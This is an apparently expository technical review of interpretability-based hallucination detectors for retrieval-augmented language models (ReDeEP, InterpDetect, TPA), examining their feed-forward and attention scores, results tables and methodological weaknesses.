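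These results show that the selected components affect the output more than neighboring ones do, but not that FFNs cause hallucinations in normal use by adding too much knowledge. Multiplying an FFN's write by ten gives later layers a state unlike any they were trained on, so the output may degrade for reasons unrelated to stored facts. For example, if the residual stream has length 10 and an FFN adds a vector of length 2 at a right angle to it, the stream normally turns by about 11 degrees. With the write multiplied by ten, it turns by about 63 degrees.

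The choice of loss is also a problem, because a truthful answer can become less probable when the altered model favours nonsense as well as when it favours a false claim from memory. The paper treats a larger loss as a greater tendency to hallucinate without checking what the altered model would write. Matching by layer also doesn't control for the size of the writes. If the chosen FFNs already wrote larger vectors than their neighbours, multiplying everything by ten would disturb the stream more for the chosen FFNs. A closer test of the claim would reduce these FFNs' writes slightly while the model is hallucinating and check whether it starts following the document again.

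The published version adds an experiment that comes nearer to this. It removes one FFN at a time from Llama2-7B and measures "parametric knowledge bias", for which larger values mean a stronger pull towards the model's own knowledge. The questions come from the first 1,000 examples of three standard datasets:

| Dataset | Intact model | Without last FFN (layer 32) | Without FFN in layer 16 | Without FFN in layer 1 |
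|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1.44% | 0.52% | −1.61% | 1.33% |
| SQuAD | 5.10% | 1.24% | 2.18% | 3.30% |
| Natural Questions | 4.45% | 2.55% | 2.16% | undefined |

The bias fell in every case where the researchers could compute it, which supports the idea that FFNs pull the model towards its own knowledge. Removing the middle FFN had a larger effect than removing the last one on two of the three datasets, which fits less well with the emphasis on late layers. The undefined entry comes from a division by zero, which may mean that the model no longer gave enough usable answers. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the altered models still answered correctly, and a damaged model could show less bias simply because it recalls less of everything.

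### The combined score

ReDeEP's token-level version adds up PKS over a chosen set of FFN layers, F, and subtracts the summed ECS of a chosen set of heads, A:

H(t) = α Σ PKSₗ(t) − β Σ ECSₗ,ₕ(t)

The first sum runs over the layers in F and the second over the heads in A. The answer's score is the average of H(t) over its tokens, and a high score suggests a hallucination. The paper presents this as a regression, but the researchers fixed α at 1 and tried values of β between 0 and 2 instead of fitting the weights statistically.

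The chunk-level version splits the document and the answer into pieces of up to 256 characters with a small overlap. For each piece of the answer, it finds the piece of the document that a head attended to most. A separate embedding model, BGE, then converts both pieces into vectors, and their cosine similarity replaces the token-level ECS. PKS changes much less, since the program only averages it within each piece of the answer and then across pieces.

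Chunk-level ECS uses the language model's attention only to select a passage, and a separate model scores how closely the answer resembles it. If the whole document fits into one chunk, every attention head gets the same score. The chunk-level detector therefore partly measures text similarity, and its results are less informative about the language model's internal states than those of the token-level version.

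### Detection results

The main evaluation uses RAGTruth and Dolly (AC), a set of summarisation, question-answering and information-extraction tasks provided with accurate context. Neither dataset had labels for all the models' answers, so three annotators with graduate-level qualifications added the missing labels. The published paper's main results cover only the Llama 2 models. The Llama 3 comparisons below come from the January 2025 preprint by Sun and colleagues.

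| Dataset | Model | ReDeEP, token level | ReDeEP, chunk level | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama2-7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 (RAGAS) |
| RAGTruth | Llama2-13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 (SEP) |
| RAGTruth | Llama3-8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 (SAPLMA) |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama2-7B | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.711 (TruLens) |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama2-13B | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.721 (EigenScore) |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama3-8B | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.704 (TruLens) |

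All values are AUROCs. RAGAS and TruLens use GPT-4o-mini to check the answer against the document. SEP and SAPLMA train small classifiers on hidden states, and EigenScore measures the consistency of meaning in the model's internal representations.

At least one version of ReDeEP has the highest AUROC in every row, but the token-level version scores below some baselines in two of them. On Dolly with Llama2-7B, TruLens and length-normalised entropy score higher. With Llama3-8B, so do TruLens, RAGAS and P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true. Baselines also do better on some other measures. For Llama2-13B on RAGTruth, a method in which two language models cross-examine each other detected 84% of hallucinations, compared with 74% and 72% for the two versions of ReDeEP, though these figures depend on each method's detection threshold.

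Several of the margins between detectors are small for the amount of data. The paper's mitigation experiment uses 450 answers per model on RAGTruth and 100 on Dolly, and the detection results are consistent with test sets of the same size. With balanced classes, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02 on 450 answers and 0.05 on 100. Detectors scored on the same answers share some of this error, so the differences between them can be more reliable than these standard errors imply, but the paper reports no confidence intervals.

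The paper also reports results only for all tasks combined. If restaurant descriptions contain more hallucinations than question-answering responses and typically have a higher PKS, a detector's AUROC can be higher simply because PKS differs between the tasks. Separate results for each task would show whether this happens.

ReDeEP has a clearer advantage in speed. With Llama2-7B, it took 0.20 seconds per query at token level and 0.12 at chunk level, compared with 4.02 seconds for RAGAS, its closest competitor on RAGTruth. However, *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors based on internal representations, the group that includes ReDeEP, as limited in accuracy.

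### How much the FFN readings add

An ablation tests each score without the other. The table below combines its AUROCs with the settings that Sun and colleagues chose for the full detector:

| Dataset and version | Model | Heads used | FFN layers used | PKS alone | ECS alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, token | Llama2-7B | 1 | 10 | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| RAGTruth, token | Llama2-13B | 2 | 17 | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
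| RAGTruth, token | Llama3-8B | 3 | 30 | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |
| RAGTruth, chunk | Llama2-7B | 3 | 4 | 0.618 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| RAGTruth, chunk | Llama2-13B | 9 | 3 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.824 |
| RAGTruth, chunk | Llama3-8B | 2 | 5 | 0.608 | 0.692 | 0.729 |
| Dolly, token | Llama2-7B | 4 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.688 |
| Dolly, token | Llama2-13B | 4 | 5 | 0.664 | 0.686 | 0.723 |
| Dolly, token | Llama3-8B | 1 | 1 | 0.633 | 0.611 | 0.670 |
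| Dolly, chunk | Llama2-7B | 7 | 3 | 0.638 | 0.755 | 0.795 |
| Dolly, chunk | Llama2-13B | 11 | 3 | 0.679 | 0.738 | 0.842 |
| Dolly, chunk | Llama3-8B | 1 | 1 | 0.733 | 0.617 | 0.735 |

PKS alone does better than guessing in all twelve rows, so the change across FFNs carries some information about hallucination. On RAGTruth, however, ECS predicts hallucination better than PKS in every row. At token level, adding PKS to ECS raises the AUROC by only 0.9, 1.4 and 1.9 points for the three models. If the ablation used the same settings as the full detector, a single attention head achieves an AUROC of 0.723 in Llama2-7B, and adding readings from ten FFNs raises it by about one point.

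PKS adds more at chunk level, up to 10 points for Llama2-13B on RAGTruth. On Dolly the two scores are closer, and in the last row, for Llama3-8B, PKS accounts for almost all of the combined result. But that row is hard to reconcile with its token-level counterpart. PKS alone reaches 0.733 in one case and 0.633 in the other, even though both versions use one FFN layer and differ only in how PKS weights the tokens of an answer. The two versions may have selected different layers. With about 100 answers, a gap of this size could also be largely due to chance.

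The detectors use between 1 and 30 FFN layers. For Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, the token-level detector on RAGTruth uses 30 FFNs and the detector on Dolly uses one. It is hard to see the Knowledge FFNs as a distinct group within a model if their number depends this much on the dataset.

Sun and colleagues used labelled data to choose ReDeEP's settings. They ranked heads and layers by how strongly their scores correlated with hallucination, then searched for how many of each to keep, from 1 to 32. They used a validation set for RAGTruth and two-fold validation for Dolly, which tunes the detector on one half of the data and tests it on the other. Each half of Dolly would contain only about 50 labelled answers. ReDeEP needs no gradient training, but it needs labelled answers for each model and dataset.

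In the paper's sensitivity analysis, the AUROC on each model changed by only about 0.01 to 0.02 as the number of FFN layers varied, so the results do not depend on a lucky choice of that number. This also suggests that it makes little difference which FFNs the detector reads, contrary to the idea that a few specialised ones are responsible for hallucinations.

### The scale of PKS and the repeated baselines

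The PKS values in ReDeEP are very small. ReDeEP multiplies the differences between hallucinated and truthful answers by 10⁷ to plot them, and another plot implies average scores of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, a JSD of that size corresponds to one token's probability rising from 0.500 to 0.502. Late FFNs usually have a greater effect than this. In the letter-counting study by Datta and colleagues, the last FFN alone widened the gap between the wrong and the right answer by about 8 percentage points.

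Neither version of the paper explains the scale. The program may average over the vocabulary where the JSD formula calls for a sum, but this is only a guess from the size of the numbers. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so undoing the average would turn 2 × 10⁻⁶ into 0.064, an unremarkable JSD. Dividing every score by the same constant would not affect the AUROC of PKS alone, because the answers would keep the same ranking.

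But it would affect the combined score. An average ECS is around 0.2 for one head, while values of 2 × 10⁻⁶ from 30 FFNs add up to 0.00006. With scores of the plotted size and α fixed at 1, the FFN term in the printed formula would be far too small to change the ranking, so the detector would perform like ECS alone. Since the reported results differ from those of ECS alone, the researchers must have rescaled PKS at some point, but neither version describes how.

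A separate problem is that four of the baselines, SelfCheckGPT, perplexity, length-normalised entropy and energy, have identical results for Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, to four decimal places, on both datasets and every measure. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because most of these methods use the model's own probabilities and the two models produced different answers. The same results appear in both the preprint and the published version.

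The SelfCheckGPT rows for the 13B model are most likely copies of those for the 7B model. SelfCheckGPT caught 0.1897 of the hallucinations on Dolly, which is 11 out of 58. Other methods' results for the 7B model also fit a total of 58, while most of those for the 13B model fit 55, and no whole number out of 55 gives 0.1897.

None of the four is among the strongest baselines, but their true results for the larger model could be much better than the printed ones. Focus, another uncertainty-based method, scored 0.623 with the 7B model and 0.789 with the 13B model on RAGTruth. The paper therefore does not establish how far ReDeEP outperforms simple uncertainty measures on Llama2-13B.

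### AARF and SEReDeEP

Sun and colleagues also use the token-level score to change the text as the model generates it. When the score exceeds a threshold, their method, Add Attention Reduce FFN (AARF), multiplies the outputs of the selected attention heads by a number above 1 and those of the selected FFNs by a number below 1. These factors were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly.

GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the unmodified models and judged which were more truthful:

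| Dataset | Model | AARF better | Tie | AARF worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama2-7B | 155 | 185 | 110 |
| RAGTruth | Llama2-13B | 160 | 178 | 112 |
| RAGTruth | Llama3-8B | 170 | 183 | 97 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama2-7B | 28 | 54 | 18 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama2-13B | 30 | 57 | 13 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama3-8B | 19 | 66 | 15 |

AARF wins more often than it loses with every model, and on RAGTruth the margins are too large to plausibly be due to chance. On Dolly, 19 wins against 15 losses for Llama3-8B is not a meaningful difference. Reducing FFN writes is a more relevant test of over-injection than amplifying them tenfold, but AARF also strengthens attention. Without separate results for each change, we cannot attribute the improvement to reducing FFN writes.

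The judge, GPT-4o, is also fallible, as one of the paper's examples shows. The model had to use three numbered passages to explain how to boil potatoes for easy peeling. With AARF, it attributed a trick involving a drill and a toilet brush to passage 3, although the trick comes from passage 1, while the unmodified model summarised passage 3 correctly. GPT-4o preferred the answer with AARF, and ReDeEP presents the case as an example of more accurate attribution.

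Later work has reused PKS. One detector computes it in a small model to score answers from other models. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) keeps ReDeEP's division between context and memory but replaces the JSD with semantic entropy probes, which are classifiers that estimate from hidden states how much the meaning of a model's answers would vary.

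## InterpDetect: scoring one model's answers with another model's feed-forward blocks

ReDeEP needs the activations of the model that wrote the answer, so it cannot score text from a model available only through a commercial interface. In *InterpDetect* (2025), Tan, Huang and colleagues at the company Pegasi AI avoid this restriction by running the finished answer and its source document through a separate, very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and computing ReDeEP's two scores there, so the answer can come from any model. They tested the method on financial questions answered by Qwen3-0.6B itself and by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They counted a claim as a hallucination if the source document did not support it.

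### The detector

The questions come from FinQA, a dataset based on the financial reports of large US companies. An answer may require a calculation as well as a lookup. For example, one question asks for the growth rate of a division's operating income. InterpDetect scores each sentence of the answer separately, much like ReDeEP's chunk-level version. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. InterpDetect computes an External Context Score (ECS) for each of the 448 heads, again using the embedding model BGE, and a Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS) for each of the 28 FFNs.

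These 476 measurements overlap heavily, since any two heads that select the same passage have the same ECS. A filter for measurements that correlate above 0.9 with one another left 341. ReDeEP adds up a few selected scores with fixed weights, whereas InterpDetect trains a classifier on everything that remains. Tan and colleagues compared four kinds and chose a support vector classifier, which looks for the boundary that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of flagged items that are hallucinated, with recall R, the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags:

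F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On held-out sentences, the classifier reached an F1 of 76.6%. Flagging every sentence would score about 60.6%, since about 44% of all the sentences counted as hallucinated. The measurements clearly carry some information about the labels, but the result may be optimistic. The reported recalls imply that the held-out set had 339 hallucinated sentences, a tenth of the total, which suggests that the researchers split the data by sentence rather than by answer. If so, sentences from the same answer, with the same source document, appeared in both the training and the held-out data.

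### How the answers got their labels

The first labels came from KR Labs' *LettuceDetect*, a small text-only model that marks the parts of an answer that the context does not support. Two language models then judged each answer as a whole. Llama 4 Maverick judged all of them, and the second judge was gpt-oss-120b for Qwen's answers and Claude Sonnet 4 for GPT-4.1-mini's, to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family. The researchers kept an answer if at least one judge agreed with LettuceDetect, which left 1,852 of the 3,000 training answers.

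The researchers discarded an answer when both judges contradicted LettuceDetect, whereas a majority vote would have reversed its label. The remaining labels are therefore LettuceDetect's own, each supported by at least one judge. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth, which does not focus on financial calculations, and it may flag a correctly calculated figure because the figure does not appear in the document.

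Discarding 38% of the answers probably makes the task easier, because checkers tend to disagree about ambiguous cases. The code's *Preprocessing Pipeline* guide applies the same filter to the test answers, but someone using the detector would need a verdict on every answer. If a detector were right on 80% of the kept answers and 50% of the discarded ones, its overall accuracy would be about 69%. The guide's sample commands also filter by LettuceDetect's confidence, which may be why some answers were discarded.

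### What carried over from ReDeEP

InterpDetect reproduced one of ReDeEP's main observations. In Qwen3-0.6B, average PKS was higher in hallucinated answers in nearly every layer, though not the last, and PKS correlated positively with the hallucination label in the later layers. ECS was higher in truthful answers for all 448 heads, but as in ReDeEP, the heads' results are not independent of one another.

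Tan and colleagues used all the heads because they did not find in Qwen3-0.6B the link between ECS and copying heads that Sun and colleagues had found in Llama 2. The link may be specific to certain models, but the two studies also used different datasets and versions of ECS. There is less reason to expect copying strength to matter at chunk level, where heads only select passages.

InterpDetect does not test PKS and ECS separately. Only 28 of the original 476 measurements come from FFNs. In ReDeEP's ablation on RAGTruth, ECS alone outperformed PKS alone in every comparison. InterpDetect therefore confirms that late-layer PKS is associated with hallucination labels, but it does not show that PKS improves detection.

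### Results on whole answers

InterpDetect flags an answer if it flags any sentence in that answer. Tan and colleagues compared it with language models asked to judge whether the answer was faithful to the document, and with checking tools that use GPT-4.1. All values in the table are percentages.

| Detector | Precision, Qwen's answers | Recall, Qwen's answers | F1, Qwen's answers | Precision, GPT-4.1-mini's answers | Recall, GPT-4.1-mini's answers | F1, GPT-4.1-mini's answers |
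|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpDetect | 63.9 | 89.8 | 74.7 | 62.9 | 94.0 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 93.0 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 66.3 | 76.9 |
| RAGAS | 68.5 | 89.8 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
| TruLens | 89.6 | 53.9 | 67.3 | 49.1 | 96.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, asked directly | 70.3 | 20.3 | 31.5 | 78.8 | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Flagging every answer | at most 66.3 | 100 | at most 79.8 | at most 50.0 | 100 | at most 66.7 |

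The last row is an estimate, because the paper does not state how many test answers were hallucinated. The recalls of all the detectors are consistent with 128 hallucinated answers from Qwen and 83 from GPT-4.1-mini. With those counts, we can calculate each detector's number of false alarms from its precision and recall. Each false alarm is a clean answer, so there must be at least 65 clean answers from Qwen, based on InterpDetect's false alarms, and at least 83 from GPT-4.1-mini, based on TruLens's.

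On GPT-4.1-mini's answers, InterpDetect beats flagging everything by at least 8.7 points. On Qwen's, the published figures are not enough to tell whether it does better. Flagging everything would score higher if the test set had 86 or fewer clean answers. It probably had more, because the researchers chose the TruLens threshold that maximised F1 and reached only 67.3%. If they tried a threshold that flags every answer, flagging everything cannot have scored above 67.3%.

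Detectors with similar F1 scores can also make very different errors. On GPT-4.1-mini's answers, the F1 scores of GPT-5 and InterpDetect differ by only 1.6 points, but GPT-5 caught 55 of the 83 hallucinated answers with 5 false alarms, while InterpDetect caught 78 with 46. Many of InterpDetect's false alarms probably occur because a single flagged sentence is enough to flag the whole answer. The classifier wrongly flagged about 15% of the supported held-out sentences. If such mistakes were independent, an answer of four sentences, about the average length, would have a 48% chance of at least one false flag even if every sentence were supported.

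Tan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 has low recall on these answers because GPT-4.1-mini's fluent writing hides subtle errors from the models that check it. Another possible explanation for some of the low recall is that some labels are wrong because LettuceDetect and one judge marked correct calculations as unsupported. In that case, InterpDetect could gain an advantage by reproducing mistakes in the labels it was trained on.

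### What the reader's feed-forward blocks can measure

Tan and colleagues assume that a well-grounded answer should draw more on the context than on a model's memory. They call this assumption model-agnostic and conclude that any model's internal signals can be used to check it. The nearly equal F1 scores on the two models' answers seem to support this, but the two test sets contain different answers and probably different proportions of hallucinations. The paper implies that Qwen wrote the training answers, while the sample commands in Pegasi AI's *InterpDetect* code repository generate them with GPT-4.1-mini. If the classifier was trained on GPT-4.1-mini's answers, its result on that model would not show that it works on another model's answers.

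The causal interpretation has a more basic problem. Suppose a report gives revenue as $48 million and GPT-4.1-mini writes "$52 million". GPT-4.1-mini's state at the dollar sign helped produce the wrong number. When Qwen processes the finished answer, its state at the dollar sign depends only on the text up to that point, so its PKS there would be the same if the next token were "48". The wrong number can affect Qwen's PKS only from that number's position onwards, after the error has happened.

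Qwen's FFNs therefore cannot have caused the error. A higher PKS must reflect something else, such as a clash between the number and the document, unfamiliar wording, or a calculation too hard for a small model. Readings from before the error may also help detect it if they indicate a difficult question. In each case the score depends on both how the text fits the context and what Qwen predicts. ECS is even less related to how the answer was generated, because BGE computes the similarity and Qwen only selects the passage.

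The mechanistic account is plausible for widely repeated misconceptions, but much less so for figures in one company's annual report. Language models trained on similar text may learn the same misconceptions, so Qwen's FFNs might push towards the same wrong answer that GPT-4.1-mini's did. Some financial errors do not involve stored facts. In the paper's sample entry, the answer gives a growth rate of −20.7%, but its own formula, −2,161 divided by 10,327, gives −20.9%.

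When Qwen processes an answer that it wrote itself, with the same prompt, it should compute nearly the same states as it did while writing, so its FFNs could have contributed to the error. But the detector's success on these answers is weak evidence that they did, because the same kind of detector also works on another model's answers, whose errors Qwen's FFNs could not have caused. InterpDetect nonetheless concludes that hallucinations come from over-reliance on parametric knowledge, although it reports only correlations and no interventions. Running the detector on the same answers with states from the model that wrote them, and then with states from an unrelated model, would show how much the writing model's own states add. The writing model would have to be open.

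### Evidence from other readers

Other work, mostly without FFN readings, supports the practical idea of using a separate model as the reader. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trained a logistic regression on the middle-layer states of a model that processes the context, the question and a finished answer, using 15,090 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth. With a 14-billion-parameter reader, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.842 on answers by Llama-2-7B and 0.916 on those by Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.746 and 0.824 for ReDeEP, which used the internal states of the models that wrote the answers. These results show that good detection does not require the answering model's FFNs, but not that outside readers are inherently better, because the probe had far more labelled data.

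RAGTruth contains answers from six models, and leaving one of them out of the training data lowered the probe's AUROC by at most about 0.02. This is much stronger evidence than InterpDetect's single transfer test that detection doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer, although all six models date from 2023. The probe also worked better on middle layers than on the last one, by 0.054 to 0.078, whereas ReDeEP and InterpDetect emphasise late FFNs.

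In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) explicitly treat hallucination as a question of how well an answer matches its source. They trained classifiers on measurements from seven readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In their random forest, one of the component classifiers, the amount and spread of attention to the source accounted for over 88% of feature importance. The size of the FFN writes, which they compare to PKS, had indicated hallucination but indicated the opposite on a new dataset with longer documents. A reader's FFN activity therefore seems to depend on the kind of text it receives as well as on whether the answer is supported. The paper's separate results for each writer are uninformative, because the data did not record which writer produced each answer and the groups were formed artificially.

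When there is no source document, detecting factual errors depends more on what the model reading the text knows. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors on five models to recognise invented names, dates and citations. A detector's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on text from the model it was trained on. All the detectors did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a smaller model doesn't know enough to recognise some true statements.

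A model's own states may still contain information that a second model's states lack. A footnote in *HACK* (2025) reports that a probe trained on data specific to a model detected that model's hallucinations better than a probe trained on non-specific data. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) used probes on the answering model's own states for FinQA questions. Among answers that stayed the same in all eight resamples, the probes detected errors with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best output-based measures. Wang's abstract reports no comparison with a second model reading the answers, so it is unclear whether such a model would have missed these errors.

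### Practical use

A separate scoring model can check answers from closed models, and one detector can be used for several answering models. The scoring model cannot correct the answering model, however, because correction methods such as AARF need access to the model generating the text.

InterpDetect is also slow. Computing its scores took an average of 42 seconds per answer on an Nvidia L4 graphics card, partly because it converts states from every layer into probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The Grounding Probe took 0.06 to 0.2 seconds on a faster card, the A100. Tan and colleagues suggest keeping only the late layers to save time, but do not test this.

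Thresholds also need checking when hallucinations are rare. On answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, only about 10% of which were hallucinated, the Grounding Probe's F1 at its default threshold was about 0.40, compared with 0.76 overall for the same reader. InterpDetect's precision would also fall if hallucinations were rarer than in its test set.

A reader has no access to the writer's internal states, so its most direct competitors are programs that compare the answer with the document. LettuceDetect is one such program, but it cannot be compared fairly with InterpDetect because it supplied InterpDetect's labels. Rathmayr and colleagues used RAGTruth's human labels instead. Their best probe of a reader's internal states ranked answers better than LettuceDetect, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.864, but had a lower F1 at the default threshold. Averaging the two scores raised the AUROC to 0.924,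 so the reader's internal states added information that LettuceDetect missed.

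## TPA: splitting a token's probability among model components

The Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS) in ReDeEP and InterpDetect measures how much an FFN changes the prediction, but not whether the FFN makes the model's chosen token more or less likely. If an FFN changes the probabilities of three tokens from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the JSD is the same whichever token the model writes next. *TPA* (Lu, Lu et al., 2025) replaces this measure with the change in the written token's probability, which is +0.3 if the model writes the second token and −0.3 if it writes the first.

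TPA, short for Next Token Probability Attribution, measures how much each component of the model changes a token's probability, so that the contributions add up to the token's final probability. A classifier then uses these contributions to detect answers inconsistent with the retrieved context, which Lu and colleagues assume to be relevant and correct. TPA reads the token's probability before and after each FFN at the position where the model predicts the token, so both readings describe the step that produced it.

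The signed measure also discards information. If an FFN only swaps the probabilities of the second and third tokens and the model writes the first, the FFN's contribution is zero, although the JSD is positive.

### A reading without the final normalisation

TPA reads the probability of token y from an intermediate state z with a probe function:

Φ(z, y) = [softmax(W · z)]ᵧ

This function is a formula and needs no training, unlike the classifiers that are also called probes. It differs from the logit lens by leaving out the final normalisation, which TPA counts as a separate contribution. With P(y) for the probability that the model actually gives the token, the contributions are:

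- Initial embedding: Φ(x₀, y)
- Attention in layer l: Φ(uₗ, y) − Φ(xₗ₋₁, y)
- FFN in layer l: Φ(xₗ, y) − Φ(uₗ, y)
- Final normalisation: P(y) − Φ(x_L, y)

One advantage of leaving out the normalisation is that an FFN changes a token's logit only through what it adds to the residual stream. In a normalised reading, it also rescales everything already in the stream.

But the states no longer have the scale or learned adjustments of the unembedding matrix's usual input, which adds to the bias that the ordinary logit lens already has in early layers. For example, if the raw logits are all close to zero, the function gives each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens a probability of about 0.00003. The contributions of all the layers are then tiny, and the method attributes almost all of the token's probability to the final normalisation.

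The normalisation term also depends on how far apart the tokens' raw logits are. Suppose the last layer gives three tokens raw logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the normalisation triples them. The top token's probability rises from 0.665 to 0.950, so the normalisation contributes 0.285 without changing the order of the tokens.

Some of the credit that TPA gives to the final normalisation may belong to FFNs. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues described are in FFNs but act on the output through the final normalisation. Their output barely changes the readings that TPA takes before and after their FFN, so their effect appears in the normalisation term instead.

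### Why the contributions add up

Lu and colleagues prove that the contributions add up exactly to the final probability:

P(y) = Φ(x₀, y) + Σₗ [Φ(uₗ, y) − Φ(xₗ₋₁, y) + Φ(xₗ, y) − Φ(uₗ, y)] + P(y) − Φ(x_L, y)

The proof is a telescoping sum, in which neighbouring terms cancel. Within each layer, Φ(uₗ, y) is added once and subtracted once, leaving Φ(xₗ, y) − Φ(xₗ₋₁, y). Summing over all layers leaves Φ(x_L, y) − Φ(x₀, y). Adding the embedding and normalisation terms cancels both of these, leaving P(y).

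For example, in a model with two layers and a vocabulary of two tokens, the written token's probability depends only on its lead, which is its logit minus the other token's. A lead of d gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). In this example, the final normalisation doubles the lead. The last column of the table shows what happens if each intermediate reading includes this doubling, as a normalised reading would.

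| Step | Raw lead after the step | Probability in TPA | Contribution in TPA | Contribution with normalised readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial embedding | −1 | 0.269 | +0.269 | +0.119 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0 | 0.500 | +0.231 | +0.381 |
| FFN, layer 1 | 1 | 0.731 | +0.231 | +0.381 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 2 | 0.881 | +0.150 | +0.101 |
| FFN, layer 2 | 1 | 0.731 | −0.150 | −0.101 |
| Final normalisation | 2 | 0.881 | +0.150 | 0 |
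| Sum | | | 0.881 | 0.881 |

Both sums are exact, but the two FFNs together contribute 0.081 in TPA and 0.280 with normalised readings. Any readout would give an exact sum, because the last term makes up whatever is missing. Even a function that returned zero for every intermediate state would do so, with the final normalisation receiving the full 0.881. The theorem therefore guarantees that the terms add up to the whole probability, but not that each component gets the right share. To test the shares, researchers could remove a component's write and compare the fall in probability with the contribution TPA assigns to it.

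The example also shows that a component's contribution depends on when it acts. The first FFN raises the lead by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. Their direct effects on the logits cancel, but their contributions to the probability do not, because the same change in logits moves a probability near 0.5 further than one near 0.9.

TPA adds up the FFN contributions of all layers before the classifier uses them, so a large rise in one layer and an equal fall in another look the same as no change. The classifier also can't give more weight to the late layers, where Sun and colleagues found the clearest difference between truthful and hallucinated answers.

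### Dividing the attention share

TPA divides the attention contribution among four sources: the user's query, the retrieved context, the earlier tokens of the answer, and the token at the current position. It begins by dividing each attention block's contribution, ΔP_att, among the block's heads. If head h adds Δzₕ to the written token's logit, its share is

ΔPₕ = ΔP_att × exp(Δzₕ) / Σⱼ exp(Δzⱼ)

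Lu and colleagues motivate this rule with a first-order approximation. For a small change, the probability moves by roughly p(1 − p) times the sum of the heads' logit contributions, where p is the probability read before attention. The approximation suggests shares proportional to Δzₕ, but the rule uses exponentials because proportional shares become unstable when the heads' contributions nearly cancel. The shares still add up to the block's total.

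They also give every head in a block a contribution of the same sign. Suppose the first attention block in the example has two heads, which change the written token's logit by +1.5 and −0.5. The rule gives them contributions of about 0.20 and 0.03, so the head that lowered the token's logit still gets a positive contribution. If no head changes the logit much, all heads get nearly equal shares, about 3% each in Llama2-7B, which has 32 heads per layer. The rule also ignores each head's effect on rival tokens.

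Lu and colleagues argue that the approximation works because models often hallucinate with high confidence, which makes the neglected terms small. But those terms depend on the readings at each layer, and a token's probability can take any value at intermediate layers even when the final output is confident.

TPA then splits each head's contribution in proportion to its attention weights. If a head places 60% of its attention on the retrieved document, the document gets 60% of that head's contribution, even if the information from the document made the written token less likely. The split therefore doesn't measure the document's effect on the token, and a low contribution from the retrieved context is only a rough sign that the model relied little on the document.

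### From tokens to a verdict

The result is seven contributions for each token: four from the attention sources, and one each from the FFNs, the initial embedding and the final normalisation. Lu and colleagues reason that a large FFN contribution is normal for words such as "the" or "of" but suspicious for a named entity. They therefore label each word with its part of speech, using the language-processing library spaCy, and average the seven contributions separately for nouns, numerals, prepositions and so on. With 18 categories, this gives 126 numbers per answer. A category that doesn't occur in the answer gets zeros.

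The classifier is an ensemble of five XGBoost models, each of which combines many small decision trees. The five models vote on whether the answer is hallucinated, and the average of their probabilities is the score used to compute AUROC.

Grouping by part of speech raised F1 over plain averages by 1.8 to 4.6 points on RAGTruth and by 8 to 22 points on Dolly (AC). The Dolly gains are less reliable because the dataset has only 100 answers per model. For each test answer, the researchers trained the classifier on the other 99, so it had more measurements than training examples.

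TPA can in principle process a finished answer in one pass by teacher forcing. Lu and colleagues instead processed each answer token by token to save memory, which took about 20 seconds each on an A100 graphics card. Much of the computation comes from converting states into probabilities over the whole vocabulary twice per layer.

### Detection results

The models are chat or instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3. The main comparisons on RAGTruth include ReDeEP and two newer detectors, NoVo and TSV. NoVo uses the sizes of selected attention heads' outputs, and TSV adds a trained vector to the model's states to separate truthful answers from hallucinated ones. All values in the next table are AUROCs.

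| Model | TPA | ReDeEP, chunk level | NoVo | TSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.761 | 0.661 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.868 | 0.824 | 0.851 | 0.812 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.821 | 0.729 | 0.826 | 0.777 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.910 | – | 0.842 | 0.797 |

TPA outperforms ReDeEP on all three models for which both have results. The gap on Llama3-8B would be smaller with ReDeEP's token-level version, which scored 0.752 there. NoVo's results are closer to TPA's, and it scores slightly higher than TPA on Llama3-8B.

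The comparison with ReDeEP does not isolate the value of the signed contributions, because ReDeEP adds up its scores with fixed weights, while TPA trains a flexible classifier on 126 measurements. Training the same classifier on PKS values grouped by part of speech would test the change from JSD to signed probability more directly.

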